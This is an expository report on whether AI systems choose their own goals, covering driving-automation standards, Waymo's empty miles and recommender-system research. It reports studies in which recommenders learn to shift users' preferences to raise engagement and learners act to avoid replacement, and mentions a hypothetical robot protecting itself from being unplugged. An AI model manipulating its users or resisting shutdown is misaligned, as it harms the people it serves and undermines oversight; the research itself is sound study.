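But the same reasoning would show that people have no goals of their own, since hunger and fear come from evolution and much of the rest of their motivation comes from upbringing. An agent's goals can therefore be its own even if its motivations came from outside.

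A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor may still have made medicine her own goal, even though her parents, unlike evolution, had a purpose. So the fact that the factory wants its tyres fitted doesn't by itself show that the robot's goal isn't its own. It matters more that the woman can weigh medicine against other things she cares about, and that her parents can't rewrite her preferences if she chooses the violin, whereas the factory can rewrite the robot's preferences.

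The finality argument is also weaker for an agent with several values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an intelligent agent as having a conglomerate of values rather than as an optimiser with one overriding goal. Such an agent can judge one of its values by the others, which the chess robot cannot do because it values only chess.

### Purposes of one's own

Another way to answer the sceptic is to find a difference between people and machines that doesn't depend simply on who supplied their motivations. Shea argues for one in a November 2026 paper in *Mind & Language*, which he summarises in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He argues that AI agents and living things both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that living things have purposes of their own, while AI agents currently act for purposes imposed from outside.

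Shea attributes this to the way purposes arise in nature in synergy with goal-directed behaviour. He thinks current AI systems lack this process, even when they pursue goals their makers didn't want. The robot that learned to drive to the queue instead of bay 4 would still have no purpose of its own. If Shea is right, an organism's purposes can be its own even though evolution shaped them, so his view avoids the regress.

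The difference could disappear if purposes began to arise in AI systems as they do in living things. Shea doesn't think this requires biological material, and he sees "tiny hints" of it already. He also stresses that developers could instead keep making AI systems more powerful as tools without giving them purposes of their own.

Shea argued in the earlier *Representation and Agency* (2026) that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. But unity alone wouldn't make a purpose their own. A fleet of warehouse robots could work in perfect unity on deliveries, and the purpose would still be the company's.

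### A system told to choose its own goals

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to choose its own goal and pursue it, and the agent decides to catalogue the mosses of Portugal. The agent is obeying the user, but it is also selecting a goal, since the instruction didn't specify one. The assistant who planned the pleasant evening in Lisbon was in a similar position, but knew that the evening should be pleasant.

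Whether the agent has chosen a final goal depends on how it settled on cataloguing moss. If it ranked possible projects by a utility function its developers wrote, cataloguing moss is only a subgoal, as making paper clips was in Dennis's hierarchy. If it picked a project at random, it selected a goal the way a die roll would. Training might also have left it with a preference for botany that nobody intended. Nobody would then have chosen the goal for it, but on Shea's account that would not be enough to make the purpose its own.

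Another test is whether the agent would keep pursuing the goal if the user cancelled the instruction. An agent that had adopted the goal in Castelfranchi's sense would drop it. A teenager who takes up the drums because her parents told her to find a hobby is obeying them, but if she keeps drumming after they ask her to stop, drumming has become her own goal. The test is less conclusive for a machine, because a program with a faulty stop command would also carry on.

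Luck and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an autonomous agent generates the goal of giving up its autonomy, for instance by deferring to an expert, and obeys for that reason. The moss cataloguer makes its selection because someone told it to, and the instruction alone doesn't give it a final goal.

### Acting for reasons

Unlike the faulty program, the drummer presumably has a reason to continue. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, make acting for reasons the test of autonomy. They criticise Luck and d'Inverno, among others, for treating autonomy as independence. A child who insists that two plus two is five because that is his autonomous choice has misunderstood the word. They quote the philosopher Alan Donagan, who called it "a vulgarity" to think that autonomy means the power to do as one likes.

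Hooker and Kim hold that an autonomous action can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only physical causes, but a person who holds their breath to stop the hiccups is acting for a reason. The reasons must be coherent, though not necessarily good, and Hooker and Kim argue that coherence requires acting ethically. If a reason justifies an action for one agent, it must justify it for every agent to whom the reason applies. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, so convenience can't coherently justify lying. Hooker and Kim conclude that a truly autonomous machine can't act unethically, though they don't argue that anyone can or should build one.

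The paper clip AI is a difficult case for this argument. If every agent with the same reasons made paper clips, there would be more paper clips, so the AI's reasoning doesn't defeat itself as the liar's does. Hooker and Kim also rule out interfering with other agents' plans, because an agent that interfered would have to endorse the same interference with its own plans. But a machine that valued only paper clips could consistently endorse that, and let others dismantle it whenever this would produce more paper clips. Even if their argument worked, it would show that the machine wasn't autonomous, which wouldn't make it safe.

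Their emphasis on reasons does help distinguish choosing a new final goal from merely ending up with one. A machine that chose its new goal would need a reason that explained the change. The chess robot could have such a reason for taking up checkers only if doing so protected its chess, as it does when the owner threatens to unplug it. A machine with several values could have a better reason, such as finding that its old goal conflicted with everything else it valued.

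## Do self-driving cars choose where they go?

Unlike the chess robot and the paper clip AI, which are thought experiments, self-driving cars already carry passengers. Engineers' common reference for which parts of driving the software takes over is the standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, prepared it with the International Organization for Standardization. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 5 car can drive wherever an ordinary human driver reasonably could, but by the standard's definitions it doesn't choose where to go.

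### Three layers of driving

J3016 divides driving into three layers, using a scheme that the psychologist John Michon published in 1985. The strategic layer covers whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. The tactical layer covers manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed. The operational layer covers the split-second corrections to steering and braking that drivers make without thinking.

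On a trip to the airport, choosing the airport and the motorway is strategic, passing a slow lorry is tactical, and holding the car steady in a gust of wind is operational. Rules for unusual traffic conditions often belong to the tactical layer. For example, after a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo told California's regulator that it designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop.

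SAE calls the tactical and operational layers together the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes "trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". At Levels 1 and 2, the software does part of this task while a human driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the software does the whole task while it is running. Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ in whether a person must be ready to take over and whether the system works only in certain places or conditions. The levels do not differ in who picks the destination. The standard's example of Level 5 is a car that can complete any trip "once programmed with a destination".

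The strategic layer includes more than goal selection, because it also covers the choice of route, which is a means of reaching the destination. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, the company's technology decides the route "all on its own", so the car does some strategic work without selecting the rider's goal. The lower layers also contain small goals, since a car that decides to overtake must then work out how to get in front of the lorry.

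J3016 uses the word "goals" for things smaller than a destination. When a car gets stuck, a remote worker may give it "revised goals and/or tasks", such as a new path around roadworks. Choosing the car's destination counts as dispatching, even if the same person does both jobs.

The claim that even Level 5 automates only execution is therefore true largely by definition. SAE counts strategic decisions as the user's "even when partially automated", as when a driver follows a route from Google Maps. It also describes its taxonomy as a convention and says that manufacturers assign a feature's level according to what they designed it to do. Engineers evidently found this distinction useful, but a car's level isn't evidence of who or what chooses its destinations.

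### Why the standard avoids "autonomous"

SAE recommends against calling self-driving cars autonomous. Robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People later stretched it to cover everything the system does, until it meant much the same as "automated". This broader use hides whether the car depends on outsiders for important functions, such as collecting data. SAE would call a car that depends on outsiders in this way "cooperative".

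The other reason comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE holds that even the most advanced driving systems lack this capacity, because they "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands of users".

In Castelfranchi's terms, SAE denies that the cars have motivational autonomy, while its own levels describe a great deal of executive autonomy. The remark about algorithms adds little, since a machine that revised its own final goal would presumably run on algorithms too. Obedience to users is a better reason, but it is less easy to apply when a driverless car is on the road with nobody inside than when a passenger has typed in an address.

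### When a car can't finish the trip

Even with a passenger aboard, a car sometimes has to choose where to stop. When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, for example because a computer has failed or the weather is worse than the system can handle, the car needs to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 a person may have to make this stop, but at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to do it alone.

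In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car in a city centre responds to a failure by turning on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and summoning help. After other failures, the car may need to stop in its lane or drive back to the depot. The choice can depend on the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping on the spot.

The passenger asked to go to the airport, but the car stopped on the hard shoulder. It replaced the passenger's goal with a new one, stopping, which served the standing goal of safety that the designers had supplied. Stopping wasn't a subgoal of the trip, because it didn't help the car reach the airport. Similarly, people wrote the rule that led the underwater vehicle to break off its survey when it detected sonar pings, and the vehicle applied that rule to its situation.

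SAE reconciles this with its definitions by treating the response to a failure, called the fallback, as separate from the dynamic driving task. But a Level 4 or 5 system must still perform the fallback, so it can sometimes select where the car ends up, even in a private car.

A passenger may also be able to demand a stop by pulling an emergency lever, leaving the system to select whether to stop on a nearby shoulder or in its path. If a failure disables the driving system completely, a simpler vehicle function may brake the car to a halt without selecting a stopping place.

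### Miles without a rider's destination

J3016 has a more important exception for fleets. In a ride-hailing or delivery service, software may take over trip timing, route planning and "even destination selection", as long as it serves purposes that the user has set. The user here is the dispatcher, the person or organisation that puts driverless cars into service, rather than the passenger.

SAE also uses "dispatch" in an unusual sense, to mean switching on a driverless car's driving system and putting the car into service. The car may then complete many trips during the day. Someone could therefore dispatch a car in the morning and leave software to choose every waiting place for the rest of the day.

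Waymo's mileage reports indicate how much driving this exception could cover. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), MIT researcher Awad Abdelhalim analysed the company's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission from August 2023 to December 2025. Abdelhalim counted 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles, and found that the cars carried a passenger for about 54% of those miles.

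The other 46% combines two different activities. Some of it is driving to a confirmed pick-up, where a rider has already told the car where to go. The rest is repositioning and waiting for requests, when no rider has set a destination. Platform Aeronaut compiles monthly figures from the same filings, and those for December 2023 to December 2025 cover 85.3 million of the miles. They add up as follows:

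| What the car was doing | Had a rider set the destination? | Miles (millions) | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositioning or awaiting a request | No | 27.7 | 32.5% |
| Driving to a confirmed pick-up | Yes | 11.8 | 13.8% |
| Carrying a passenger | Yes | 45.8 | 53.7% |

The cars therefore drove about a third of the distance, or 70% of the empty miles, without a destination from any rider. Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley found a similar split for January 2024 to September 2025. According to the news report *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*, he found that 44% of miles were empty and that about two-thirds of those were not on the way to a pick-up.

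Empty driving to pick-ups fell from 20% of all miles in December 2023 to 12% two years later. Abdelhalim thinks this is probably because a larger fleet with more riders can spread its cars more evenly. He found no trend in repositioning, whose monthly share in these figures ranged from 27% to 41%. In the first half of 2026 it was about 27%, although the public figures for those months are incomplete.

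The one-third share of miles is only a rough guide to how often software picks a destination, because the filings don't distinguish a car heading to a particular parking place from one driving around until a request comes in. They also don't show whether a program or an employee chose where the car should go.

Conventional services such as Uber and Lyft also involve empty driving, over 40% by an estimate Abdelhalim cites. Each of their drivers decides where to wait for the next fare, whereas in a driverless fleet the operator decides. Waymo's policy research manager argues in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that the company has a strong reason to decide well, because it pays for every empty mile, while the older platforms leave that cost to their drivers.

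The same article describes limits on where Waymo's cars may wait. The company prioritises off-street car parks, allows only one of its cars to wait on each side of a block, and avoids using the same spot repeatedly. It also asked researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine to model cars that park at the kerb between rides, and empty miles fell by more than 60% in the model. These figures come from a company that wants access to kerb space. Still, the limits show that people decide in advance which destinations are acceptable and leave the choice among them open.

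### The cul-de-sac in Atlanta

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead end in northwest Atlanta, told WSB-TV that driverless cars had started to appear there about two months earlier. For the previous couple of weeks, large groups of empty Waymos had been driving in, circling the cul-de-sac and leaving, usually early in the morning. One neighbour thought that 50 had come between six and seven o'clock the previous day. When a resident put a child-shaped warning sign in the road, eight cars got stuck turning round.

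The figure of 50 is one person's estimate, but FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes residents' videos of more than a dozen cars. In an earlier case in San Francisco, a resident quoted in GBH's *Self-driving Waymo cars gather in a San Francisco neighborhood, confusing residents* (2021) saw up to 50 cars on some days in a dead end on 15th Avenue.

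Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". It added in a statement to ABC News that it had worked "with our fleet partner" to do so (Bernabe, 2026, *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac*). The partner was presumably Uber. When the two companies announced their Atlanta service, Waymo (2024) said that Uber would manage and dispatch the cars while Waymo remained responsible for the driving system. Waymo also told FOX 5 that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand. It didn't explain why they had gone to Battleview Drive.

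The residents mainly complained that the cars were there at all. One wanted them to "stay on main traffic roads" unless they were picking someone up. This suggests a problem in the strategic layer, but it doesn't show whether the destination, the route or the fleet's goal was at fault.

The fleet software may have chosen Battleview Drive as a place for cars to wait. If so, each car drove correctly to a badly chosen destination. For the fleet as a whole, however, the error was in execution, because the destination was only a means of having cars near future riders. As with the warehouse robot, the answer depends on which system we are describing.

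The cars might instead have been heading somewhere else, on a route that wrongly ran through the dead end. That would also be a fault in execution for the individual car. Waymo's phrase "routing behavior" fits this explanation best, but a company could use those words for almost anything about where its cars go. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Safety Concerns in Atlanta Neighborhood* attributes the problem to a "routing glitch" without specifying what it was.

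It is also possible that the software did exactly what its objective function required. Suppose it scores each waiting place by how many minutes it would save the next rider, and gives the cul-de-sac 6 points and a car park on the main road 5. The cul-de-sac always scores higher, so every car goes there, no matter how many have gone before. If the company subtracts half a point for every visit in the past hour, the cul-de-sac's score falls to 4.5 after three visits, and the fourth car goes to the car park.

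In this last case nothing would be malfunctioning, and somebody would have to decide how much the residents' quiet is worth compared with a rider's time, as the manager had to put a value on an hour of travel. A Waymo spokesperson acknowledged to FOX 5 that positioning cars for demand shouldn't come at the expense of a neighbourhood's peace of mind. The limit on returning to the same spot, which the company described three months later, is one way to write that preference into the software.

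The public evidence doesn't establish which explanation is right, but none of them suggests that the cars had goals of their own. Either the cars carried out the fleet's goal badly, or that goal was incomplete.

### Three questions for three cars

The questions from the beginning of this report separate cases that the word "self-driving" lumps together:

| | Private car | Robotaxi with a rider | Empty robotaxi awaiting a request |
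|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the goal? | The owner, who entered a destination | The rider, who booked a trip | The company, which set an aim for the fleet |
| Who decides what it leaves open? | The car, which chooses manoeuvres and perhaps the route | The car, which chooses the route and manoeuvres | The dispatcher or fleet software, which chooses where to wait |
| Who can change it? | The owner | The rider, through the app | The company and any partner that dispatches the cars |

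In a private car, the person who wants to get somewhere usually sets the destination. A person also sets it when the car is empty. SAE gives the example of an owner who sends a Level 5 car to the airport to fetch relatives. Nobody is aboard on the way there, but the car is driving to a destination that a person chose, as a robotaxi does on its way to a confirmed pick-up.

A robotaxi rider has nearly as much say. According to Waymo's FAQs, riders can change the destination, have the car pull over or cancel the trip. But they can travel only within the company's service area, so the company limits which goals they can give the car. In both cases, the car may abandon the destination after a serious failure and choose a place to stop.

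When a robotaxi is waiting for a request, the company's aim may be as broad as keeping waiting times short across a city. That aim doesn't specify Battleview Drive, and the car could serve it by waiting in many other places. If software chooses the place, it is selecting a destination in the ordinary sense, though only as a subgoal of the fleet's aim. The company can change that aim or rule out a street. Residents can't do either directly, so those on Battleview Drive had to contact Waymo, their city council member and the state's transport department.

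## Whose goals does a recommender system pursue?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as posts in a social media feed, to show each person and in what order. It ranks its options by a score that a company designed, as the fleet software that sent cars to Battleview Drive may have done. A feed's score usually depends on how people react to what they see, and what they see can also change them.

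### How a feed puts posts in order

X, the platform formerly called Twitter, released a new version of its ranking code in August 2026, an event covered in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). The program first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. According to X, some come from accounts the user follows and others from a search of the wider platform. A model then predicts how likely this user is to react to each post in about sixty ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. Finally, the program multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

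score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The program multiplies these weights by predicted chances, not by counts, and the chance that a given user will report a given post is tiny. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, the program selects 50 posts and shows up to 35.

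Suppose a user follows both a friend, who follows her back, and a newspaper columnist, who doesn't. The friend has posted a holiday photo and the columnist a political argument. If we ignore all but three of the predictions, the scores might be:

| | Friend's photo | Columnist's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a reply | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a report | 0% | 0.02% |
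| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Score with a reply weight of 20 for friends | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The columnist ranks first under the basic weights. But X has raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow the user back, which puts the friend first even though the user and the posts are the same.

Whoever sets these weights selects part of the goal, as whoever set the value of the manager's time did in the booking program. The weights are constants in a configuration file, and the model that makes the predictions doesn't edit them. Formally, then, the company supplies the objective function, and the system finds the posts that score highest without selecting any part of the goal.

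Companies also revise what they are aiming for. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* relates. Platforms change such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

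The user has goals too. She may have opened the app to see how her friend's holiday is going, or to fill ten minutes at a bus stop. The formula has no term for either purpose and counts only her likely reactions, which may be a good or poor guide to what she came for.

### Raising the score by changing the user

The booking program could raise its score only by finding a better flight, because nothing it did changed how much the manager valued an hour. A feed can raise its score either by finding posts that suit its users better or by changing what its users want so that they are easier to suit. The company put the software in charge of ordering posts, but nobody authorized it to change what users want.

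In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call the second method user tampering. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's later preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea in a simulation with five artificial users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each run, a program made 30 recommendations, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. They also added a rule that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, a simplified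 version of an effect that some studies of social media have found.

The program learned to work in three phases. For about the first quarter of the run, it tried out articles to learn which side the user was on. During the second quarter, it showed a left-wing user mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to a user who was now much keener on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist mostly centrist articles.

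Showing right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. As a rough calculation, thirty left-wing articles, each with a 40% chance of a click, would bring 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that chance to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, the run would bring about 17 clicks, nearly all from the 22 left-wing articles that followed.

But a cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the run and then keeping to whichever source had done best. It had no strategy for polarising users, though it may have polarised some by accident. Even so, the learning program settled on tampering each time the researchers retrained it.

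### Next clicks and long-term engagement

A recommender trained to get the next click is rewarded only for the user's immediate reaction. One trained for long-term engagement is rewarded for total engagement over many recommendations, so an early recommendation can raise its reward by changing how the user reacts later.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two in another simulation. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and made users in certain parts of the circle more predictable and therefore easier to engage. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

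| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found the items worthless by their original preferences. The next-click recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. Adding a penalty for shifting preferences brought the long-term recommender much closer to what users originally wanted, with slightly less engagement than the next-click version.

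Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training for the next click doesn't reliably remove the incentive to change people. In one small test, an action lost a learner half a point immediately but gained it one point in the next round. Learners trained only on the present round avoided the action. When the researchers added an outer training loop that periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, the learners often took the action, because those that had taken it were more likely to avoid being replaced.

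Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. With 20 recommenders in the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. The population typically collapsed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by losing the users it finds hard to predict. Moving the recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

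All three teams built simulations in which a recommender could change its users, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where the long-term recommender would do so. The results show that ordinary training can find this strategy where it exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms or how much a real feed could gain from it.

### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the underlying problem with an imaginary user called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps scores

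−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

Over one step this loses 100 points, and over two it breaks even. From three steps on, the recommender does better by converting him.

The calculation judges each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. It is the formula V_t from the chess robot's case, except that the changing preferences now belong to a person and the machine chooses whether to change them. Judging everything by his initial preferences, as V_0 does, would protect Bob. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts.

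Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards. Each either rewarded some influence that people would probably object to or was so cautious that in many cases the system could do nothing. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the later ones.

A longer horizon can also discourage bad influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users distrust the feed, a loss that isn't included when a recommender is optimized only for the next click. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In these examples, looking further ahead encouraged influence with early losses and later gains, and discouraged influence with the opposite pattern.

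The recommender's own goal, engagement, stays the same throughout. Changing Bob is a subgoal that serves it, as recharging served the robot's deliveries. But this subgoal changes what Bob wants, perhaps even what he wants for its own sake. A system can therefore help select a person's goals even if it selects none of its own.

### Do feeds give people what they say they want?

Evidence from real platforms is mixed. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. They asked each user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in a journal in 2025).

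Users preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings vary. They liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other side. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so extra time was weak evidence that people wanted the political content they were getting.

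Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without narrowing the feed in this way. A platform choosing from millions of tweets, rather than twenty, might also find polite ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

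*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young American adults as they designed news feeds for imagined people with particular values. It found that ranking by stated preferences was a promising complement to ranking by engagement. Participants suspected that platforms keep ranking by engagement because it suits their business, not because it reflects what users value.

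### Are the effects too small to matter?

Large experiments have often found that changing a feed doesn't change the people who use it, which is evidence against the idea that feeds reshape people's goals. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and detected no effect on their political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. As in the Meta study, switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they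 were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A study that only switches the algorithm off could therefore miss an effect it has already had. However, only about a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, so they may not be typical. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

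The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to reorder, add or replace posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted things like constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because people who write posts would adapt too.

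The researchers replaced the companies' goals with their own, which the users hadn't chosen either. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking evidently had not maximized the time these users spent there. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The small effects count against the more alarming accounts of what feeds do to people. A system that could greatly change its users should have larger effects in six months. But the experiments mostly measured political attitudes, and a feed might change other things more easily, such as a person's taste for short videos. The experiments also can't distinguish tampering from a side effect. X's algorithm may have changed opinions even though the change didn't help it meet its training objective. To find out, researchers would need to know what the same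 training would have produced if users' opinions could not have changed.

### Telling the feed what to do

Several research systems let people state what they want from a feed instead of having it inferred from their clicks. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one by Kolluri and colleagues, in which users reorder their feeds in real time according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. A language model judges how well each post fits a value. Users can thus set some of the weights that the company would otherwise set alone.

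*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a similar idea by showing people two feeds of twenty tweets side by side, one ordered by values and the other by Twitter's engagement ranking. Both feeds drew on the tweets Twitter's algorithm had already selected for that person. This made the comparison fair and realistic, since a platform would probably add such a feature on top of its existing system. It also meant that the user's values could only change the order of tweets chosen to serve the company's objective.

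People may not know in advance what to ask for, as with the manager's evening in Lisbon. *Compass* (2026) therefore asks people to reflect on their feed while they scroll and keeps adjusting the feed, instead of relying on settings they choose once. *Compass* concludes that this can meaningfully narrow the gap between what engagement ranking delivers and what people want on reflection.

Instructions in ordinary language are also underspecified. If a user asks for less outrage, it is unclear whether that includes a friend's furious post about her landlord, and whoever trained the classifier has already partly decided this. A feed that follows such instructions perfectly could still narrow what people see, as reordering tweets did in Milli and colleagues' study.

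### Who controls the feed?

The company sets the goal of an engagement-ranked feed by choosing which reactions to count and how much weight to give each. The ranking software determines what that goal leaves open, mainly which posts to show. If its training rewards later engagement, the software can also determine whether the feed caters to users' existing preferences or changes them.

The company can change the goal by editing a few weights. Users can follow, mute or block accounts, and on X in 2023 they could switch to a chronological feed, but none of this changes the weights. The research systems would give users more control if platforms adopted them.

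A robotaxi rider can also change the destination, and the ride doesn't normally affect where the rider wants to go. A feed, however, may already have changed the person giving it instructions. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the people who switched the algorithm off used the most direct control X offered over their feeds, but their chronological feeds still drew on lists of accounts that the algorithm had helped them build.

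## Would an AI that only advises or predicts leave the choice of goals to people?

Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best ones to a driver, who decides whether to follow one, whereas a social media feed acts on its own rankings. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that far more powerful AI could work like Google Maps. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that assumed advanced AI would act on some goal and was studying how to make that goal safe.

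Karnofsky called AI systems that only advise or predict "tools", as opposed to "agents". In his 2012 essay, excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, both kinds start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely results and other high-scoring options. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can therefore build a tool by replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

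Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). "You tell it your goal," Karnofsky wrote, and the program returns instructions for reaching that goal. The user can then add constraints or change the goal. For the trip to Lisbon, the manager would enter the conference hall and nine o'clock on Monday, look at three itineraries, rule out night flights and ask again. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, because it was not programmed to maximise a score through what it displayed.

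Tallinn replied that anyone could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the next action and carried it out. For example, the program could query which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a tool this powerful would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world, so the safety of leaving the choice of goals to people depends on who gets to choose.

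Karnofsky also remarked that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he considered "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Self-driving cars were hard to build, but Google thought they were worth attempting, and its project became Waymo, which now sells rides in them.

### Who acts and who decides

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided advanced AI into types by what people ask of it. An oracle answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to his book on the subject, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. With Karnofsky's tool added, the types compare as follows:

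| | What people give it | How long the goal lasts | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A goal and constraints | Until the user has a plan | The user |
| Oracle | A question | Until it has answered | The person who asked |
| Genie | A command | Until it has carried out the command | The genie |
| Sovereign | A broad objective | Perhaps indefinitely | The sovereign |

Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles because the oracles in the discussions he had seen were agents, either locked in a box or built to "wish" to answer helpfully. The tool he described had no overall aim.

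The boundaries between Bostrom's types are blurry. A genie told to keep a company profitable for fifty years would hardly differ from a sovereign. A genie that previewed its actions and waited for approval each time would do most of what a tool does. The guide adds that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they could all ultimately achieve the same things. They differ in how often a person gets to set a new goal and in how much the last instruction leaves open.

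Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who acts. Whether its goals are given or chosen depends on who decides what to aim for. These can come apart in either direction:

| | A person decides the goal | The system decides the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts | A driver follows a suggested route to the airport | A graduate takes up the career that a chatbot picked |
| The system acts | A robotaxi takes a rider to the airport | A warehouse robot practises routes it chose itself |

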